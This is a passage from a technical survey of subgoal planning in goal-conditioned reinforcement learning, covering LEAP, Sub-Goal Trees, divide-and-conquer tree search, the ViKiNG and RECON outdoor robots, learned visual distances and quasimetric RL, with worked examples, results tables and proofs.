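LEAP minimizes this objective with the cross-entropy method, an optimizer that works from scores alone and needs no gradients:

1. Draw a set of candidate plans at random from a Gaussian distribution, centered on zero in the first round.
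2. Score every candidate with the objective.
3. Keep the best few and discard the rest.
4. Compute the mean and the spread of the survivors in each dimension, and use them as the new Gaussian.
5. Repeat, so that the candidates gather around good plans.

For a small example, take a plan with one subgoal and a vector with one number, z. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.05z² plus a constant that is the same for all candidates and can be dropped. Six draws from the first Gaussian might give these results:

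| Candidate | z | Shortfall, start to subgoal | Shortfall, subgoal to goal | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -1.5 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.11 | 5.11 |
| 2 | -0.4 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 0.01 | 3.61 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.00 | 2.10 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 3.24 |

Candidate 1 is close to the start and leaves nearly the whole journey for the second leg, while candidate 6 is close to the goal and leaves nearly all of it for the first. If the method keeps the best three candidates (3, 4 and 5), the Gaussian's mean moves from 0 to 0.9 and its standard deviation shrinks from 1 to about 0.45. The next six draws will mostly fall between candidates 3 and 5.

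The penalty helps prevent the planner from choosing meaningless subgoals that the value network scores well by mistake. Suppose z = 6 decodes to a meaningless image, and the value network, which was not trained on such images, gives both legs a shortfall of 0.1. Without the penalty, this candidate would beat all the others. With it, the score is 0.1 + 1.8 = 1.9, worse than candidates 4 and 5.

For the image tasks, LEAP draws 1,000 plans per round, keeps the best 5% and runs 15 rounds. The first planning step therefore evaluates 15,000 plans with up to four legs each, which takes 60,000 value estimates. Search on the Replay Buffer needs only about 2,000 estimates per decision once its table is built, but it repeats them at every step, while LEAP optimizes only three times in 100 steps.

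### Tests of LEAP

Nasiriany and colleagues tested LEAP on three tasks in which heading straight for the goal fails. In the first, an agent inside a U-shaped wall has to reach a point just beyond the closed side, so it must first move away from the goal. In the second, a simulated robot arm has to push a puck to one place and then move its hand to another. In both tasks, the agent observes images taken from above. In the third, an ant-like robot has 600 steps to walk around a long wall. Here LEAP uses 11 subgoals, and the agent observes the robot's joint angles and position instead of images. All methods trained on random starts and goals, but the tests used deliberately difficult ones.

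The most informative comparison is with TDM-25, the same 25-step policy without the planner, which did poorly. A policy trained for the full 100 steps did better, coming second to LEAP. LEAP got the puck to within 10 cm of its target after 400,000 training steps, and the 100-step policy needed five times as many. That distance is still outside the 6 cm that counted as success. On the ant task, only LEAP got around the wall. Ants trained with Hindsight Experience Replay or HIRO, which learns to set subgoals instead of planning them, didn't try to go around.

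The ant result depended on the autoencoder's training data, which consisted of examples of the ant in valid positions throughout the maze, always with the same orientation and joint angles. The planner therefore searched a space that already excluded the inside of the wall.

In ablations, the cross-entropy method found better plans than four gradient-based optimizers, and the policy performed better with those plans. Training the policy's image layers from scratch, instead of reusing the autoencoder's, slowed learning but did not prevent success. Optimizing pixels directly was by far the most damaging change. The resulting subgoals could score well on the objective without depicting anything in the environment, because the optimizer had found images for which the value network's estimates were wrong. Graph search finds wormholes in much the same way, but a graph limits the errors to pairs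 of states the agent has seen.

The penalty on unlikely vectors is a partial remedy. Raising λ gives more realistic subgoals but worse values for the legs, so λ has to be tuned for each task. On the puck task, any λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 worked well, while the ant needed 0.1. The penalty also treats each subgoal separately. A realistic image of the puck in a far corner may show a state that the agent cannot reach from where it is, and only the value function can keep the planner from choosing it.

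### Practicing with planned subgoals

The autoencoder's limits became clearer in more cluttered scenes. In *Planning to Practice*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2022) ran LEAP on tabletop tasks with a robot arm, a drawer and two movable objects. Most of its subgoals were noisy images with duplicated arms and objects. The researchers attribute this to LEAP generating subgoals without taking the current state into account. Many arrangements of the table are possible, but only a few can follow from the current one.

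Planning to Practice gives the decoder the current state as well as a random vector. The decoder trains on pairs of states from the same recording, so it learns to produce states the robot could reach some steps later. To build a plan, it generates the first subgoal from the current state, the second from the first, and so on. The planner searches for vectors that bring the last subgoal close to the goal and, as in LEAP, penalizes infeasible legs and unlikely vectors. It starts with eight subgoals about 60 steps apart, then fills in finer ones at intervals of 30 and 15 steps.

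The larger change is that Fang and colleagues use planned subgoals to guide practice. The robot's recordings show only short actions, such as opening the drawer, in trajectories of 5 to 150 steps. The target tasks combine several of these actions, such as moving a can that blocks the drawer and then opening it. A policy that can do each action separately may still fail, because the first action can leave the robot in a position from which no recording of the second begins. The researchers therefore let the robot practice the whole task while following the subgoals, and continued to train the policy on the results. Even an attempt that misses its subgoal adds useful data.

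| Task | Success before practice | Success after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation 1 | 53.3% | 84.9% |
| Simulation 2 | 22.1% | 59.9% |
| Simulation 3 | 35.5% | 49.3% |
| Real robot A | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| Real robot B | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| Real robot C | 25.0% | 50.0% |

In simulation, the same policy network's success rate levelled off between roughly 0% and 30% when it practiced with only the final goal, or with subgoals from LEAP or another earlier planner. The newer planner therefore made practice more effective, in addition to any help it gave during the test. There is less evidence from the real robot. Every success rate there is a multiple of 12.5%, so each could come from as few as eight attempts.

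### Splitting a journey in half

LEAP optimizes all its subgoals together, Planning to Practice generates them in order from first to last, and a recursive planner chooses the middle one first. *Sub-Goal Trees* (Jurgenson, Avner et al., 2020) derived the recursive approach from finding shortest paths between all pairs of states.

Let V_k(s, g) be the cost of the cheapest path from s to g in at most 2^k steps. V₀ is then the cost of a single step, and infinite if one step isn't enough. Any longer path has a middle state m, so

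V_k(s, g) = min over m of [ V_{k-1}(s, m) + V_{k-1}(m, g) ].

Each round doubles the maximum path length, so V₁ covers paths of up to two steps, V₂ up to four and V₃ up to eight. For an eight-step path, the planner uses V₂ to choose state 4, then V₁ to choose states 2 and 6, then V₀ to choose states 1, 3, 5 and 7. Choices made with the same function don't depend on one another, so the planner can make them in parallel.

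| Length of path | Decisions in sequence, one state after another | Decisions in sequence, middle first |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 64 | 64 | 6 |
| 512 | 512 | 9 |

The total number of states to choose stays the same, but the number of decisions that must be made one after another falls from N to log₂ N.

Errors also accumulate more slowly when the planner splits the path in the middle than when it moves one state at a time. Suppose every update of the value function adds an error of at most ε, so the estimate for a path of n steps may be off by about nε. A planner that moves one state at a time makes N choices, and each can lose an amount proportional to the distance still to go, so the losses can add up to the order of N²ε. A planner that splits in the middle can lose about 4Nε on the first choice. The next two choices concern paths half as long and can lose 2Nε each, which adds another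 4Nε. Each of the log₂ N rounds adds the same amount, for a total of 4N log₂(N) ε. These are worst-case limits for deterministic environments, and actual errors may be much smaller.

Jurgenson and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated seven-joint robot arm that had to reach around a wall. Here a trained network predicted each midpoint directly, without evaluating alternatives. They compared it with a network that predicted the subgoals in order.

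| Number of subgoals | Middle first | In order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.6% | 67.6% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 59.3% |
| 7 | 97.3% | 48.7% |

The network that predicted subgoals in order did worse with more of them, as the error analysis would suggest. However, the test placed the arm exactly at each subgoal before it attempted the next segment, so it measured plan quality, not whether the arm could follow a plan from start to finish.

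A smaller experiment did execute the plans, using a goal-conditioned policy that moved a point among obstacles. On average, the point stopped 0.58 units from its goal without planned subgoals and 0.29 units away with them. Its collision rate rose from 2% to 6% with the subgoals, no doubt partly because it travelled further.

### Tree search over subgoals

Splitting a route into single steps is unnecessary if the policy can already reach more distant subgoals. *Divide-and-Conquer Monte Carlo Tree Search For Goal-Directed Planning* (Parascandolo, Buesing and colleagues, 2020) therefore lets the planner decide when to stop splitting. Its value function gives the probability that the policy will reach a goal, and a plan's score is the product of these probabilities across its segments.

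For example, suppose the policy has a 5% chance of reaching the goal directly. With a subgoal in between, the two legs have chances of 90% and 80%, so the plan scores 72%. The planner then looks for a subgoal within the second leg. If it finds one that splits the leg into two with chances of 95% each, the leg's chance rises to about 90% and the whole plan's score to 81%. If no subgoal improves a leg, the planner does not divide it.

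The number of possible plans is enormous, so the planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of options gradually and spends most of its effort on the promising branches. For a leg from s to g, it considers the subgoal m with the highest

V(s, m) · V(m, g) + c · p(m) · √N / (1 + N_m).

The first term is the estimated success of the two halves. The second rewards splits that the search has rarely tried. N is the number of visits to this leg, N_m is the number of visits to this particular split, and c is a constant. A trained network supplies p(m), the probability that m is a good place to split. It learns from past trajectories to predict the state halfway between two others.

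Parascandolo and colleagues first tested the planner in random mazes on a grid of 21 by 21 cells, with a policy that could only move to an adjacent cell. The planner could evaluate 200 legs per maze, though each grid has 194,481 pairs of cells. With untrained networks, it solved fewer than 2% of the mazes. It needed only a fifth to a tenth as many training episodes to reach the same success rate as an ordinary tree search, which chose subgoals in order from the start.

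The next experiment put the mazes into a physical simulation with an ant that could walk toward a nearby target but couldn't see walls. The planner did about as well as it had on the grid. An agent that learned without planning solved only about 10% of the mazes after 100 million episodes, while the planner's networks were trained for 65,000. Both planners received a complete map of each maze, so these results provide little evidence about planning from images.

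The ordinary tree search failed to learn the ant task at all. Parascandolo and colleagues attribute this to its training examples, from which it learned to place each subgoal right next to the last, even in long corridors the ant could walk down without subgoals in between. The failure may therefore be due more to how they trained the proposals than to the order of planning.

Like wormholes in a graph, overly optimistic value estimates can lead this planner to plans that the paper calls "delusional". Splitting in the middle does not prevent this.

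### What replaced these planners

Later methods deal with impossible subgoals mainly by keeping subgoals close to recorded states. *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (Haramati, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic data step by step, to generate states a limited number of steps ahead on the way to a goal. When the agent acts, the method generates several candidates, discards those that the value function rates as out of reach, and picks the remaining one closest to the goal. If that state is no closer than the current one, the policy receives the final goal instead. The method still searches over subgoals, but it uses the value function only to choose from a short list of plausible states. Adding it to an existing agent raised the success rate on the hardest of the paper's object-moving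 tasks to more than two and a half times the original.

*Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, He and colleagues, 2026) still uses recursive splitting. The method first checks whether the policy can reach the final goal from the current state. If the estimated cost is too high, a network replaces the goal with an intermediate one, and the check repeats until the target is close enough. The method never plans the path beyond an intermediate goal, because the agent will plan again before it gets there.

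The intermediate target doesn't have to be the exact midpoint. If each replacement leaves at most 60% of the distance, six replacements reduce 500 steps to under 25. The network is trained on real states from the dataset, with more weight on those for which the longer of the two legs is short. This is the same worst-leg rule that LEAP uses. But the method doesn't compare the network's output with stored states when the agent acts, so it can produce a target that matches no real state. Ke and colleagues report substantial gains on several long OGBench tasks.

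Other work removes the search over subgoals. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses subgoals by steering a generative model toward the goal, without using the value function, because its estimates for distant goals are too noisy. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) uses one network to generate the subgoals in sequence and then the action. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) moves the splitting into training, where it improves the value function.

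The cross-entropy method remained in use after LEAP. *VPFlow* (2026) describes it as a standard planner for world models, where it usually optimizes a sequence of actions instead of subgoals. Optimizing actions can also lead the search away from the training data, and *VPFlow* counters this by searching over the random noise that its policy turns into actions.

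## Graph search on an outdoor robot (ViKiNG, 2022)

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulation, and the graph planners started with observations of the place they had to navigate. *ViKiNG* (Shah and Levine, 2022) tested graph search outdoors on a small wheeled robot, in places the robot had never visited. The robot received a photograph of its destination, rough GPS coordinates, and a road map or satellite image. It builds its graph as it drives, using one learned model to estimate distances and another to suggest, from the map, where to look next. Both models take the destination as an input, so a new destination needs no new training. The learned distances worked on physical hardware in unfamiliar surroundings.

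### Distances from recorded drives

The first network takes the robot's current camera image and an image of a possible subgoal. It predicts the number of half-second time steps the drive there will take, the first action, and the subgoal's position relative to the robot. The learned distance and the base policy are therefore two outputs of the same network.

Training uses no rewards. Shah and Levine take two moments from one recorded drive. If they are 40 steps apart, the network is trained to predict a distance of 40 and the action the robot took at the earlier moment. This avoids the errors that build up when one estimate is used to correct another. But the network learns how long the recorded drive took between two places, which may be longer than the shortest route, and it learns nothing about pairs of places that no single recording connects.

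In a new place, the robot has no stored images of what lies ahead, so the network must also propose subgoals. It compresses each subgoal image into a vector z of 64 numbers and makes its predictions from z and the current image. Training minimizes

-log q(a, d, x | z, o) + β · KL( p(z | w, o) ‖ N(0, I) ),

averaged over the recordings. Here o is the current image, w is the subgoal image, and a, d and x are the action, distance and relative position. The first term penalizes inaccurate predictions. The second keeps the vectors close to a standard Gaussian, and β sets the balance between the two.

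After training, the robot can draw a random vector z from the Gaussian and decode it into a distance, an action and a position, without a subgoal image. Unlike LEAP's vectors, z describes the subgoal only relative to the current view, so a random draw should correspond to somewhere the robot can drive.

### Exploring without a map

An earlier version of this network comes from RECON, which Shah, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid Exploration for Open-World Navigation with Latent Goal Models*, built for the same type of robot. RECON navigates from camera images alone, with no map or GPS. It stores images as nodes, uses predicted distances as edges, and counts its visits to each node. It then chooses each subgoal as follows:

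1. If the vector for the final goal is probable under the Gaussian, the robot heads for the goal.
2. Otherwise, it drives to the least-visited node nearby.
3. Once there, it draws a random vector and drives toward the place it represents.

The first rule checks whether the current image and the goal image resemble the pairs in the training data. If they don't, the distance estimate is probably unreliable, and using it could make the robot follow a false shortcut (a "wormhole").

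Shah and colleagues tested RECON in eight new outdoor environments, where it found goals up to 80 meters away in under 20 minutes. They also repeated the trials in some of these environments with parts of the method removed.

| Version | Time to find the goal | Time for a second trip |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 9 min 56 s | 25.8 s |
| No graph | 11 min 54 s | 37.4 s |
| Random actions instead of sampled subgoals | 14 min 54 s | 31.4 s |

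Removing the graph lengthened the search by a fifth and the second trip by almost half, so the graph helped more with remembering a route than with finding one. RECON kept training its network on images from the new environment, so these results don't come from the original recordings alone.

### A* with a robot

RECON does not favor exploring toward the goal over exploring away from it, so exploration becomes very slow over long distances. Dijkstra's algorithm has the same weakness. If the goal is 100 steps east of the start, and the search has found one node 10 steps west and another 20 steps east, Dijkstra's algorithm settles the western node first because it is closer to the start.

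The A* algorithm scores each node by its distance from the start plus a heuristic estimate of the distance remaining. With straight-line distance as the heuristic, the western node scores 10 + 110 = 120 and the eastern node 20 + 80 = 100, so A* continues east. If the heuristic never overestimates the remaining distance, A* still finds a shortest path.

On a computer, jumping from one node to another costs nothing. A robot has to drive there, and it has to estimate the cost of reaching a place before it has seen it. ViKiNG's version of A* therefore measures costs from the robot's current position and gives up the guarantee of a shortest path. After each drive, it scores every unvisited candidate w:

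f(w) = g + d + h + v.

Each candidate has a parent, the node where the robot was when it sampled that candidate. The term g is the length of the path through the graph to the parent, and d is the predicted distance from the parent to w. The heuristic is h = 200(1 - p), where p is the second network's estimate of the probability that w lies on a valid route to the goal. The last term is v = 20n, where n is the number of times the robot has driven to the parent. This term discourages the robot from searching the same area repeatedly.

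For example, suppose the robot is at the end of a cul-de-sac and has two candidates:

| Candidate | g | d | p | h | Visits to parent | v | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another spot in the cul-de-sac | 0 | 15 | 0.35 | 130 | 3 | 60 | 205 |
| Side road near the entrance | 80 | 15 | 0.70 | 60 | 1 | 20 | 175 |

The robot turns around, although the side road is 80 steps further away. If it had visited the spot in the cul-de-sac only once, that spot would have scored 165, and the robot would have kept looking there. In the outdoor trials, the robot backed out of dead ends and continued from another node.

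The heuristic network receives an overhead image and the coordinates of the robot, the candidate and the goal. Shah and Levine trained it to distinguish points between the start and end of a recorded drive from points on other drives. The recordings were too short to teach the network about distant goals, so Shah and Levine joined drives whose paths crossed, forming routes of up to several kilometers. This stitching uses GPS positions instead of values.

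John Wentworth expects good heuristics to depend on the environment much more than on the goal, while ViKiNG's heuristic takes both as inputs. *Long Range Navigator (LRN)* (2025) uses a learned network that marks promising distant areas in camera images without taking the goal as input. It has guided a four-legged robot and a larger vehicle over distances of more than a kilometer. *NavQ* (2025) uses two models for agents that follow written instructions. One learns what may lie ahead from random trajectories without instructions, and the other turns its output into a heuristic for the goal.

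### Outdoor trials

ViKiNG trained on 42 hours of driving. A robot moving semi-randomly collected 30 hours, and people steered the robot along sidewalks, trails and similar routes for the other 12. The average recording covered 45 meters, and none exceeded 80. The robot learned behaviors from this data that nobody programmed, such as staying on trails.

Shah and Levine report runs to goals over a kilometer away. In two longer runs, the robot followed a 2.7-kilometer hiking trail with six checkpoint images and a 2.65-kilometer suburban inspection route with five, but the average stretch between checkpoints was only about 450 meters on the trail and 530 meters on the suburban route.

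The comparison with other methods covered ten new environments, with one trial per method in each. All methods had the same recordings, camera images, GPS and satellite pictures. A trial failed if a person had to intervene because the robot had crashed or was stuck.

| Method | Under 50 m | 50–150 m | 150–500 m | Average distance before intervention, hardest trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning (imitates the recordings) | 2/3 | 1/4 | 0/3 | 19.5 m |
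| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 2/3 | 1/4 | 0/3 | 47.2 m |
| GCG (plans up to 5 seconds of actions) | 3/3 | 2/4 | 0/3 | 78.3 m |
| RECON with GPS and satellite pictures | 3/3 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 188.3 m |
| ViKiNG | 3/3 | 4/4 | 3/3 | over 250 m |

Behavioral cloning is the baseline closest to a goal-conditioned policy without a planner, though it is not ViKiNG's own policy. It succeeded in 3 of 10 trials, while ViKiNG succeeded in all 10, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison with RECON is a better test of the heuristic because RECON also builds a graph, but the evidence is weaker. RECON failed three times and ViKiNG never did. If the two were equally likely to fail, all three failures would be RECON's about one time in ten. ViKiNG was also more than three times as fast on the hardest trials.

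Shah and Levine then gave the robot bad maps, or none, describing one experiment for each condition:

- **Outdated map:** They parked a large truck across a route that was clear in the satellite picture. The robot drove up to it and found another way to the goal.
- **Wrong map:** They shifted the GPS readings so that the robot received pictures of a place about 5 kilometers away. It followed the curve of a road that wasn't there but still reached its goal, because the ground happened to be open.
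- **No map:** With only straight-line distance as a heuristic, the robot entered a dead end, backed out, and took 2.6 times as long to arrive.
- **No map or GPS:** Without any heuristic, the robot had not found the goal after 30 minutes.

The camera network controls the driving and proposes the candidate subgoals, so a bad map can send the robot the wrong way without making it drive into an obstacle. However, the wrong-map test was mild because it took place in one of the easy environments.

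### Learned visual distances since 2025

Later researchers have kept ViKiNG's graph but questioned whether learned distances should define its edges. In *Unordered Landmark Visual Navigation*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026) build a graph from unordered photographs. In simulated homes and commercial buildings, they tested ViNT, a network that predicts distances and actions between images much as ViKiNG's does. When they linked each photograph to the two that ViNT rated closest, only 52% of the edges joined adjacent places. With their own method, which matches visual details between photographs, 71% of the edges were correct. ViNT normally works with video in its original order, so this was a hard test for it.

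They also used ViNT's distances to locate the robot on a finished graph. The success rate in reaching goals was 59.6%, compared with 68.1% when their own method located the robot and ViNT only did the driving. When they retrained ViNT without distance prediction, the success rate fell to 31.0%. Learning to predict distances made the network much better at short-range driving, even though the distances worked less well than their own method for locating the robot. Ren and colleagues also showed their system replanning on a physical robot after it drifted off its route.

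Two systems from 2026 also plan over graphs. *OpenNavMap* runs Dijkstra's algorithm on a legged robot, with edge costs that reflect how easily the robot can cross the ground. *WildOS* searches for objects outdoors by planning over a sparse graph of reachable places, and uses a separate local planner to avoid obstacles.

*VLD* (2025) introduced Visual Learned Distance, which keeps the learned distance and drops the graph. Its network trained on about 2,950 hours of video, including 1,720 hours of people walking and 1,150 hours of simulated drives. The network again learns to predict the number of steps between two frames, capped at 100 steps, or about 25 meters. Pairs from different recordings are labeled with the maximum distance, so the network learns not to predict short distances between unrelated scenes. It also outputs its confidence in each estimate, which lets training put less weight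 on ambiguous pairs.

The researchers used Kendall's τ to measure whether predicted distances fall in the right order as a camera approaches its goal. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one scores 0. Over 50-step stretches of real walking video, the network scored 0.69. When trained without simulated drives, it scored 0.23, probably because people in walking videos wander and pause, while the simulated drives follow the shortest path to a goal.

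A separate policy learns to navigate in simulation. It receives the distance to the goal as a single number, along with information about obstacles and its own movement, but not the goal image. During training, the distance is the simulator's true value with added noise. Afterwards, the network's learned distance replaces it. The noise has to resemble the network's errors, which are largest when the goal is out of view. When policies were trained with generic random noise, success in one set of simulated buildings fell from 94.5% to 11.5% after the replacement. Policies trained with realistic noise still succeeded 76.2% of the time.

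A later revision of the work added trials on a TurtleBot, a small indoor robot, with five attempts at each of five goals. The trials compared the method with FGPrompt-EF, an existing policy for reaching goals given as images. The last three columns give the average number of actions in successful attempts and the number needed by a person who knew the building.

| Goal | VLD successes | FGPrompt-EF successes | VLD actions | FGPrompt-EF actions | Human actions |
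|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/5 | 0/5 | 58.6 | none | 29 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 138.4 | 326.0 | 14 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 3/5 | 298.6 | 271.6 | 36 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 5/5 | 342.6 | 75.4 | 28 |
| 5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 80.8 | 106.4 | 13 |

VLD succeeded in 22 of 25 trials and FGPrompt-EF in 15, but most of the gap comes from the first goal. On the other four goals, VLD succeeded in 17 of 20 trials and FGPrompt-EF in 15. VLD's routes were also long. The robot repeatedly turned in a full circle to find the direction with the lowest predicted distance, and the policy had learned this physical search without a planner.

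In simulation, most failures occurred because the robot kept exploring the wrong area until time ran out. The researchers suggest that a graph of visited places might help. The distances were also unreliable when the goal was out of sight. Given two viewpoints outside the goal's room, the network picked the closer one only 53% of the time.

The researchers also tried a training loss based on quasimetric learning, which pushes unrelated images apart while limiting the distance between neighboring frames, but it worked badly. In simulated houses, Kendall's τ over 20-step stretches was 0.17, compared with 0.82 for the standard loss, and the network tended to underestimate long distances.

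## Building the triangle inequality into the distance (quasimetric reinforcement learning, 2023–2026)

The quasimetric loss that performed so poorly on walking videos comes from quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), which Wang and colleagues developed on simulated tasks in 2023. QRL estimates distances with a network that cannot violate the triangle inequality, whatever its weights. A graph search shortens a route when the estimates for two legs add up to less than the direct estimate, which never happens with a QRL network. Some of the planning therefore happens during training. Later methods get a similar effect by joining short stretches of recorded trajectories during training, and most need no planner when the agent acts.

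### Optimal costs as quasimetrics

Shortest routes obey the triangle inequality because a detour is one way of making the trip, and the same argument works when actions have unpredictable results. Let d(s, g) now be the lowest expected number of steps from s to g. An agent can follow the best policy from s to some state w and then the best policy from w to g, since how it reached w doesn't affect what happens next. This takes d(s, w) + d(w, g) steps on average, or fewer if the agent happens to pass through g on the way to w. The best policy for reaching g takes no more steps on average than this one, so d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g).

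Wang and colleagues also prove the converse, that every quasimetric is the optimal cost function of some environment. Given a quasimetric d, they construct an environment where the agent can jump from any state x to any state y at a cost of d(x, y). By the triangle inequality, no series of jumps has a lower total cost than the direct jump, so the optimal costs are exactly d. A network that can represent all quasimetrics, and nothing else, can therefore represent every function a goal-conditioned learner could need. With a single fixed goal, the optimal value function has no such structure and could be any function of the state.

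The distances between states under an imperfect policy may not form a quasimetric. Suppose a policy moves from state 1 to state 2 when its goal is 2, and from 2 to 3 when its goal is 3, but stands still in state 1 when its goal is 3. The distance from 1 to 3 is then infinite, although each leg takes one step. A planner would fix this policy by giving it state 2 as a subgoal. Before ordinary value learning reaches the optimal distances, it often has to estimate those of such half-trained policies, which a quasimetric network cannot represent. Wang and colleagues therefore designed a training objective that directly targets the optimal distances.

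### Pulling states apart

The objective has two parts:

maximize the average of d(s, g) over randomly drawn states s and goals g,

subject to d(s, s') ≤ cost of the step, for every recorded step from s to s'.

Suppose the recordings contain a step from A to B and another from B to C, each of length 1. The constraints limit d(A, B) and d(B, C) to at most 1, so the triangle inequality limits d(A, C) to at most 2. Maximization raises all three distances to these limits, so d(A, C) becomes 2, the length of the shortest path. The method can therefore stitch the two steps together even if no recording goes all the way from A to C. If another recording took five such steps from A to C, it would limit d(A, C) to at most 5, and d(A, C) would still be 2. Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the objects stop moving when the shortest chain is taut.

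Without the limits on single steps, all distances would grow forever. Without maximization, a distance of zero everywhere would satisfy every constraint. Without the triangle inequality, the two recorded steps would not limit d(A, C). The example also shows a weakness, which is that d(C, A) grows without limit because no recording leads from C back to A. This is correct if there is no way back, but wrong if the way back is only missing from the data.

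In practice, training adds a penalty whose weight grows while one-step distances exceed their costs by more than a small allowance ε. The objective also gives less weight to distances that are already long. With the paper's usual settings, one more step gets almost full weight when the distance is 10, half weight at 500, and less than 1% at 1,000. This keeps training stable but, like discounting, leaves only a weak signal about very distant goals.

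For deterministic environments, Wang and colleagues prove that the ideal version of this objective recovers the true distances wherever the data cover the states and goals. They also prove a bound for the version that allows each one-step distance to exceed its cost by ε. In that version, no learned distance can be more than 1 + ε times the true one, and the share of pairs that fall more than δ below this limit is at most ε/δ times the average true distance. If the average true distance is 100 steps and ε = 0.01, at most 10% of pairs fall more than 10 steps below the limit. The experiments used ε = 0.25 and applied it to the average over steps instead of to each step. Even if the bound carried over, with the same average distance it would allow half of all pairs to fall more than 50 steps below the limit, so it guarantees little about accuracy in practice.

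### A network that cannot break the inequality

For the distance itself, QRL uses the Interval Quasimetric Embedding, which Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola published in 2022. An encoder network turns each state into a table of numbers. Within one row of the table, the distance from x to y is

d(x, y) = total length of the union over j of the intervals [x_j, max(x_j, y_j)].

Each position j contributes the interval from x_j to y_j if y_j is larger, and nothing otherwise. Any overlap between intervals counts only once. For example, three states with two numbers each could be x = (0, 2), y = (3, 1) and z = (4, 4).

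| Trip | Interval from the first number | Interval from the second number | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x to y | 0 to 3 | none | 3 |
| y to x | none | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| y to z | 3 to 4 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| x to z | 0 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 4 |

The distance from x to y differs from the distance back, and the distance from x to z is 6 through y but 4 directly. A detour can never be shorter than the direct trip. If the intervals from x to z cover a point p, then p lies between x_j and z_j for some position j. The interval from x_j to y_j covers p if y_j is at least p; otherwise, the interval from y_j to z_j covers it. The two legs of the detour therefore cover every point that the direct trip covers, so together they are at least as long.

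The full network does this for many rows and combines the results using a learned mixture of their maximum and mean. Both operations preserve the triangle inequality. With enough rows, the network can approximate any continuous quasimetric on a bounded state space arbitrarily closely.

### Tests of QRL

Wang and colleagues first used MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. Gravity makes the distances between states very asymmetric. They divided position and velocity into 160 values each, which gives 25,600 states and lets them compute the true distances. They trained on about 200,000 steps of random driving. The scores below cover nine goals, and 100 is the score of an agent with perfect knowledge of the environment.

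| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Q-learning with hindsight relabelling | 22.1 |
| Q-learning with relabelling and a quasimetric network | 85.5 |
| QRL | 85.6 |
| QRL's objective with a symmetric distance | 73.3 |
| Perfect knowledge of the recorded steps only | 75.9 |

Here the network accounts for the entire gain over standard Q-learning, which learns each action's value from the estimated value of the next state. QRL's objective did not improve the score, but with it the network learned faster and captured finer details of the true distances. QRL also beat the agent restricted to the recorded steps, so it must have generalized to steps missing from the data.

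The objective mattered more on a simulated robot arm that learned by acting. A standard algorithm with a quasimetric network was among the worst methods there. Contrastive reinforcement learning trains a network to distinguish states that followed the current one from randomly chosen states. QRL needed about a fifth as much experience as this method to learn to push an object, and a little over a third as much to learn to slide one.

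One experiment in two-dimensional mazes combined QRL with MPPI, a planner that samples many action sequences and favors those with good predicted results. A hand-coded controller scores 100 in these mazes. For random goals, MPPI scored 22 with a perfect model of the environment and 61 when it used QRL's value function. The policy that QRL trained scored 163 without any planner. The learned distance helped this planner a great deal, but using it to train a policy worked better.

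### Searching over a quasimetric

A shortest-path search over QRL's distances can never find a route shorter than the direct estimate. For a route from s to g through w₁ and w₂, the triangle inequality applies twice:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w₁) + d(w₁, g) ≤ d(s, w₁) + d(w₁, w₂) + d(w₂, g).

Applying the inequality again for each additional node extends the result to routes of any length. The result depends only on the inequality, so it holds even where the learned distances are wrong.

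Wormholes can still occur in a quasimetric network, where they can mislead the policy as well as the planner. In the earlier example, states u and v are 17 steps apart but have a learned distance of 2, with u 2 steps from the start and v 2 steps from the goal. An ordinary network might still give the correct direct distance of 20 from start to goal, in which case only a search would use the false shortcut. The triangle inequality forces a quasimetric network to estimate 6 steps or less. QRL's objective counteracts such errors by increasing distances wherever no recorded route limits them.

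Even when the distances are right, search can still help by breaking the same route into trips that the policy can manage, and Opryshko and colleagues found that agents with quasimetric distances do benefit from search. Wang and colleagues suggest using the distance as a heuristic for A*. If no one-step distance exceeds the cost of that step, d(w, g) can't exceed the true cost from w to g, so A* is sure to find a shortest path.

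### Policies with no need for a planner

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe what a policy would be like if a planner had nothing to add. They call a policy planning invariant if

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w), where w = PLAN(s, g).

A planning-invariant policy chooses the same action whether it receives the final goal or the subgoal that the planner would have given it. Their planner picks a state w that minimizes d(s, w) + d(w, g), which puts w on a shortest route from s to g. They prove that a policy that always minimizes a quasimetric distance to the goal is planning invariant if it breaks ties between equally short routes in the right way.

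They hope this gives the policy horizon generalization, which means that if it acts optimally for all pairs of states less than some distance c apart, it acts optimally for all pairs. The proof repeatedly doubles the distance over which the policy is known to be optimal. Suppose the policy is optimal for goals less than 10 steps away, and the goal is 16 steps away. Some state w on a shortest route to the goal is 8 steps away. Planning invariance means the policy takes the same action for the goal as for w, and that action is optimal for w. Since w is on a shortest route to the goal, the action is also optimal for the goal. The policy is therefore optimal up to 20 steps, and the same argument extends this to 40, 80 and beyond.

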